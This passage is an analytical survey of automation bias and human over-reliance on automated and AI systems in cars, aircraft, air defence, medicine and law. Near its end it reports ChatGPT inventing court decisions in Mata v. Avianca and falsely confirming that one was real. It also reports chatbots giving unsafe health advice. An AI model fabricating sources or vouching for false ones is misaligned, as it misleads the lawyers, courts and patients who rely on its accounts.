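The marking experiment is the best evidence for bias. Teachers could see that the suggested mark was wrong by reading a five-item checklist, which took almost no effort. The label's effect is especially hard to explain as saving effort, because the checklist was equally easy to read whoever had given the mark, and teachers thought less of the AI's ability. But the teachers also had almost nothing to lose, because the pupil was fictitious and the reward, a €0.50 donation to charity, did not depend on their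 marks. The bias attributable to AI was at most a few tenths of a point on a ten-point scale.

People who know a subject and have a reason to use that knowledge can resist wrong answers well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,440 decisions that 23 expert quiz players made about AI suggestions in competitive matches. Wrong suggestions misled the players in 1.7% of cases, and the players missed the benefit of right ones in 3.9%. The rate at which they failed to use right suggestions rose to 64.5% when an AI suggestion agreed with their own wrong first answer. This is also a bias, but towards what they already believed rather than towards machines.

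This evidence suggests that people miss errors more often because they misjudge how reliable the system is than because they show AI special deference, and that low stakes explain some of the remaining cases. To test this decisively, researchers could tell participants how often the system is wrong, then independently vary the loss from an error and the time and effort a check takes. If people who knew the error rate still skipped checks that were clearly worth making, a false belief about reliability could not be the reason.

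## How supervision weakens when a system is usually right

Someone who supervises a machine has to keep checking it for hours, usually without finding anything wrong, while someone who asks a chatbot a question has only one answer to check. Carmakers, airlines and armies rely on human supervisors to catch the errors their automated systems still make. As a system improves, its supervisor sees fewer errors and finds it harder to stay ready for the next one.

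### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that engineers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the engineers can't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

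Experiments on vigilance have shown that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Doctors who work with AI may lose skills in the same way. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive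 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly does not have that time, and probably faces an unusual fault that demands more skill than normal.

Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling valve slowly sticks, the controller pushes it harder and the temperature stays normal. When the controller reaches its limit, the operator has to deal with a serious problem without warning.

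Even an alert supervisor may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so nobody can check its reasoning as it works. The supervisor can only check whether the result looks acceptable, and the same is true of someone approving a software agent's actions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most operator training.

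### Complacency in the laboratory

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people monitor an automatic system. In two experiments, 40 people did four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

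After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant systems were unreliable, so complacency seems to depend on whether a system behaves predictably as well as on how often it is right.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. In these experiments, they became complacent only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. This fits the idea that people put their attention where it seems most needed. Doing so can be sensible if the automation catches most malfunctions and nobody else is managing the fuel.

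People who only monitored did well, but their sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so the results don't disprove Bainbridge's half-hour limit. In a later simulator experiment, people watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a partly automated car. They got worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, and they did worse when the researchers made the watching more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. A supervisor may therefore miss a failure because she is worn out from watching, even if she does not over-trust the system.

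A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A system that only highlights important data has a low degree of automation. A system that diagnoses a fault has a higher degree, and a system that also chooses and carries out the response has a still higher degree. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the outcome rose as automation increased.

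| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a breakdown. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found this decline, and the other four found none. Workload also fell with more automation, but the effect just missed statistical significance. Tau gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so we can't tell from it whether the gains outweigh the losses.

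The losses seemed greatest when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it, plausibly because people who still have to choose an action keep thinking about the situation. For experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six such experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure rests on very little evidence.

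Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings like these can predict how people perform in complex workplaces, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Three others used experts in realistic simulations, and the trade-off did not appear to differ there, but three are too few to be sure.

### Why fewer errors can leave as many undetected

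The number of errors that get past a supervisor depends on how many the system makes and what share of them she catches:

$$\text{missed errors} = \text{outputs} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor reviews 1,000 outputs and catches a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer.

| Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
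|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 2% | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

From the first row to the last, the system's errors fall by 80%, but the number the supervisor misses falls by only 20%. In the middle row, the system makes half as many errors as in the first, but the supervisor misses more. The supervisor would have to catch more than 60% of the errors in the middle row to miss fewer than in the first.

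Total harm can still fall, because correcting caught errors also costs money. If a missed error costs $1,000 and a caught one $100, the three systems' errors cost $28,000, $27,500 and $16,400. If a missed error can kill someone and a caught one does almost no harm, the 5% system is the worst.

The errors the supervisor misses also make the system look better than it is. With the first system, she finds 80 errors in 1,000 outputs, which suggests an error rate of 8%, close to the true 10%. With the last, she finds only four in 1,000. If she judges by what she has found, she will estimate an error rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate, and see even less reason to check carefully.

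### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Partly automated cars turn ordinary drivers into supervisors. The system steers and controls the speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Ford's BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with hands-free BlueCruise switched on hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes both crashes in its investigation report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

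| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the Ford | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |
| Likely distraction | Navigation system | Mobile phone |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

The NTSB named over-reliance on BlueCruise in the probable cause of both crashes. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash, where the driver had repeatedly looked away from the road. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the driver had also received two alerts to pay attention about 30 seconds before the impact. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and 27 mph over the limit, and might well have crashed without BlueCruise.

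In both cases, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, which suggests that an attentive driver could have seen them. But one of those drivers lost control and hit the barriers, so even someone watching the road may have had little time to react.

BlueCruise left the driver with more to do than many owners would have guessed. Above 65 mph, its speed control does not slow the car for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, even if the system has detected it. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned that the speed control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit.

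The car also had automatic emergency braking, which can respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to react in conditions like those of the two crashes.

After hours in a car that slows smoothly behind moving traffic, a driver could easily expect it to slow for a stopped car too. The two situations look alike to a person but are very different for the system, which is another example of the jagged frontier. Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the system.

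Ford relied on a camera to make sure that drivers kept watching the road. It alerted drivers who looked away for five seconds straight, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for four and a half seconds, glance up for half a second and repeat this indefinitely, with eyes off the road 90% of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel 150 metres during each look away. The camera also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

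Ford had early evidence that drivers might behave this way. Company documents from 2018 and 2019 show that, during development, some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the displays and messages before the launch and had found no sign since then that drivers were confused.

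Some reported problems have little to do with over-trust. The Wall Street Journal describes a man who said that when he tapped the brakes of his pickup to take an exit, the truck accelerated, hit a guardrail and rolled over. His wife, a Ford engineer, told the company they had been using BlueCruise. If their account is right, he was actively driving when the truck unexpectedly accelerated.

Starting in 2021, Ford reported 32 crashes to regulators, three of them fatal, in which its driving technology may have been switched on. The company has since announced that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Dividing the crashes by the miles would not give a reliable crash rate. The NTSB found that crash reports to regulators are probably incomplete, and hands-free BlueCruise works only on highways with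 entrance and exit ramps, which have no junctions or oncoming traffic.

Ford says its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but the technology may make them less likely to do so.

### Tesla's systems and their names

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. It identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it.

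Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 and strengthened the warnings with a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether this was enough, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the update.

In 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida bent down to look for his phone while Autopilot was on, and the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025, a jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

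The driver had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. A verdict divides legal responsibility, but it cannot establish whether he would have looked for his phone in a car without Autopilot. In a later crash, a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding the driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The use of such a system before a crash is therefore weak evidence that the driver trusted it too much.

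Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, also needs constant supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation into nine crashes in which the software did not warn drivers quickly enough that its cameras could not detect hazards in fog or other poor conditions. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

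A late warning is an interface fault, but over-trust can make the consequences worse. A driver can see fog but not how much it has affected the car's cameras. A driver who was waiting for the warning would not brake in time, though one who was already watching the road might.

Regulators and car experts called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to it. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing was deceptive. As in the false-advertising cases against AI companies, the finding did not require proof that a name had led any driver to look away. The Ford crashes also show that drivers can over-rely on a system with a much more modest name.

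Another investigation also concerns crashes into stopped vehicles. In September 2026, NHTSA began examining openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five such crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

Crash investigations cannot measure how much driver assistance reduces attention in general, because they leave out everyone who noticed a problem and braked in time. Studies that observe drivers directly avoid this bias, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes their findings as mixed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Some found that mental workload reached unsuitable levels, while others found it similar to that of ordinary driving.

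### An airliner that stopped controlling its speed

Airline pilots train far more than drivers, but they too can miss a failure in plain view. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died.

The NTSB's 2014 accident report describes how the crew lost track of their speed. The captain at the controls, who was still training on the 777, was too high on the approach. He selected an autopilot mode that made the plane start to climb, so he switched off the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the plane's speed, into a mode where it stopped doing so. The speed dropped from a target of 137 knots to about 103 before the crash. By the time the crew tried to abort the landing, they were less than 100 feet up and too slow to climb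 away.

The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring of speed to expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not explain the automatic systems well enough. The airline had encouraged pilots to use automation as much as possible, which left them little practice flying approaches by hand.

The captain believed the autothrottle would always maintain the speed. This was a misunderstanding rather than complacency, and better training could have corrected it. But the speed was on the display in front of him and his instructor, so either could have caught the error by looking.

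### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. A Patriot battery tracks and classifies objects in the air, and it can fire automatically or only when its crew decides to.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system's operating procedures in the 2003 Iraq war were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow to judge each target. But Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

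With so many friendly aircraft, a large share of alarms would be false even if the system were very accurate. Suppose it detected all nine missiles and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be false. A crew that knew only that the system was right about 99.99% of friendly flights would trust each alarm far too much.

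The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several other causes. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which limited what the crew knew about other air traffic. The crew's training had focused on recognising general threats rather than false alarms.

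The crew over-relied on the system by accepting a wrong classification. But they had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. Even if they had doubted the classification, they would have had little information to test it with.

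## Doctors, patients and medical AI

A doctor who doubts an AI system's suggestion usually has more ways to check it than a missile crew with a minute to decide. She can look at the scan again, examine the patient or ask a colleague. Some researchers test whether doctors do this in controlled studies, planting errors in the advice and counting how often doctors follow it. Others study routine care, where the errors and the patients are real but it is harder to tell what caused an outcome.

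### Controlled tests with planted errors

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists they came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

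| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied score on the 40 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right on 70% of the 40 scans, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying all of them. Inexperienced radiologists departed from roughly a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected roughly a fifth of the wrong ones, so they showed little sign of being able to tell which were right.

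Nobody read the scans without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, treats the results of simulated reading experiments like this one as needing confirmation. It also covers evidence that readers made errors of omission, with their accuracy falling sharply when the AI had missed a cancer.

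Experience seemed to protect people reading brain scans from being misled by AI in a controlled test, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the affected scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the false marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

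A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis in words, often with reasons, which may be harder to dismiss than a mark on an image. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a physician belonged to.

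Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Part of that gap reflects help the first group received from good advice, but the trial had no group working without AI to measure how much. The trial does show that physicians who had taken the course could still be misled by wrong advice, even when they were free to ignore it. A successor trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases to test whether a nudge could make them scrutinise the advice more selectively.

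The advice was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% of the time for one group in Pakistan. Doctors who use a good system would encounter far fewer errors, though they might also catch a smaller share of them.

When AI advice contains no planted errors, doctors can rely on it too little. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In a later randomized trial, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

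Physicians can also trust the same system too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), 27.4% of the outputs that physicians trusted from one reasoning model were wrong, and 52.9% of those they distrusted were right. These percentages are shares of the trusted and distrusted outputs, not rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. The published counts imply that the physicians trusted about 83% of the model's right outputs and 67% of its wrong ones. They rated their trust during a test and may act differently with a patient.

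### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Some doctors worry that AI will make them worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in routine records from four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

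In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
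|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers could not check the second possibility because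 they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They also did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The results with AI switched on make it more plausible that the mix of patients had changed. Software like this usually raises detection in trials, yet doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but both figures would be explained if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors' unaided performance had declined and that earlier trials therefore exaggerated the benefit of AI.

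Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, at 12 percentage points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to the same level.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to unlearn decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. In a reply to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals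 fail to maintain the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Two other doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, argue in the same correspondence that AI changes how doctors search, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel wall when AI was on.

The consequences for patients are also unclear. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must first determine whether the effect is real. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a reassuring signal.

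A randomized crossover trial could settle much of this. Doctors would work with and without AI for long periods in a random order, and researchers would test their unaided performance after each period.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model mainly to check what a clinician has already written. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. When an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool reviews it in the background. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Officers can ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing.

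The officer therefore usually makes a judgement before she sees any advice, and the system interrupts her only when the risk seems serious. Penda adjusted the threshold after early versions showed red alerts too often, because clinicians start to ignore constant warnings.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewing the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The research team included employees of OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, GPT-4o. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that unusually high initial error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement. The published figures do imply very high error rates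 without the tool, with diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 55%.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. That share would probably have risen if they had been leaving the thinking to the AI, although some may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

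A randomized trial in the same network found no clear benefit to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers in 2025 and analysed 9,347 of the officers' patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. However, experts rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the tool group's records more highly.

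The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. They judged about 92% of the advice safe or mostly safe, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 521 of those involved following the advice partly or not at all, since officers followed it fully in only 195 cases. In this sample, officers more often failed to make full use of good advice than accepted bad advice.

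An audit of an earlier period found more over-reliance. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from the summer of 2024, when Penda's clinicians still had to click a button to get feedback. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, which may overlap with those 115, clinicians who used the tool fully removed a risk from their first notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases, although the model's guidance nearly always matched local guidelines.

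Penda's staff had earlier checked 100 cases from that version and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, as the later audit found, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two teams probably applied different standards, so a clinic that relies on its own safety audit may trust a tool too much.

The newer design plausibly reduces over-reliance, but no study has randomly assigned clinicians to the old and new versions and measured how much harmful advice they accept.

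### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial offers stronger evidence that AI can help in routine care. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two.

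| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row is the most relevant to over-reliance, because if radiologists had cleared scans too readily when the AI rated them as low-risk, the missed cancers would have tended to appear before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of an increase in such cancers. Their rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, and the upper end of the margin of error was 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had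 set in advance.

Two features of the procedure probably limited the damage from wrong AI scores. A radiologist read every scan, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself, and a high score led to a second radiologist's reading rather than directly to a diagnosis. The remaining risk was greatest when the AI gave a low score to a scan with cancer, because only one radiologist then read it. The trial compared the two procedures as wholes, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed.

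Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's marks, and some may well have deferred to them. Their results were still better overall because the system was accurate enough for its help to outweigh its errors. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made 30% of the suggestions in their main test wrong. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists could not see the AI's result. The AI acted as an independent third reader and could send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI from influencing the first readings, but it saves less work because two people still read every scan.

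MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Its results concern one well-defined task and are little evidence of what happens when a doctor asks a chatbot an open question.

### Patients who consult chatbots

Patients are less able than doctors to check an AI's answer because they have less medical knowledge, and they must also work out which symptoms to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied both problems in a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control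 group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than the control group, which did so without one about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care.

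Over-trust explains only part of this. Many people left out important details that a doctor would have asked about. In a sample of 30 conversations, more than half began with incomplete information. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

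The chatbots nevertheless mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answer. The chatbots typically offered more than one possibility, and users were poor at picking the right one. A user who drops a correct suggestion relies on the chatbot too little, and may then rely on it too much by choosing a wrong one.

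The order of these losses affects what would help. A chatbot that asked better questions might have drawn out the missing symptoms, but a warning to trust chatbots less would not have. Newer models may ask such questions more often than the three in the trial, which date from 2024. Bean and colleagues also found that language models playing the patients got much better results than real people did, so developers who test a medical chatbot only on simulated patients may overestimate it.

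### Measured errors and documented harm

In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a controlled test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. They varied 60 cases written by clinicians to get 960 answers. When doctors considered a case an emergency, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

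Search engines show people AI answers even if they have not chosen to consult a chatbot. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported on misleading health advice in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said these patients need the opposite, because they can struggle to maintain enough weight for treatment. After the report, Google removed some summaries about liver tests, but it disputed the newspaper's overall picture and said most of its summaries were accurate.

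Both are evidence of wrong answers, but they don't show how many people followed one or became ill as a result. A patient might ignore the advice, ask a doctor or recover anyway. The 52% figure also comes from cases chosen to test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot gives poor advice in real emergencies.

A 2025 case report from doctors in Seattle describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He took it for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning, and spent three weeks in hospital. When the doctors asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it offered bromide as a substitute for chloride and said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. The doctors did not have the man's conversation, so they could not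 establish whether he had received the same answer or had mentioned that he planned to eat the substitute.

Case reports like this one depend on a doctor asking where a patient got an idea, and on the patient remembering and admitting it. They miss people who never reach a hospital and people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek care in time. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to follow a large group of patients, record what advice they received and acted on, and compare their health with that of similar people who did not use a chatbot.

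## Courts, police and welfare offices

The man with bromide poisoning had chosen to ask a chatbot about his diet. But when a lawyer, a detective or a benefits office relies on an AI system, its errors mostly harm someone who did not choose to use it. The person who accepts the wrong output is often a trained professional who could have checked it.

### Invented citations from 2023 to 2026

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, which anyone with a legal database can look up in minutes. Language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late.

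Early in 2023 Roberto Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, who had practised in New York for about 30 years, asked ChatGPT to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing the airline, and then to supply supporting cases. A colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases ChatGPT gave him. When Avianca's lawyers said they could not find several of them, the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. Schwartz got the text of the decisions from ChatGPT as well, and the lawyers filed it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it wrongly answered that it was.

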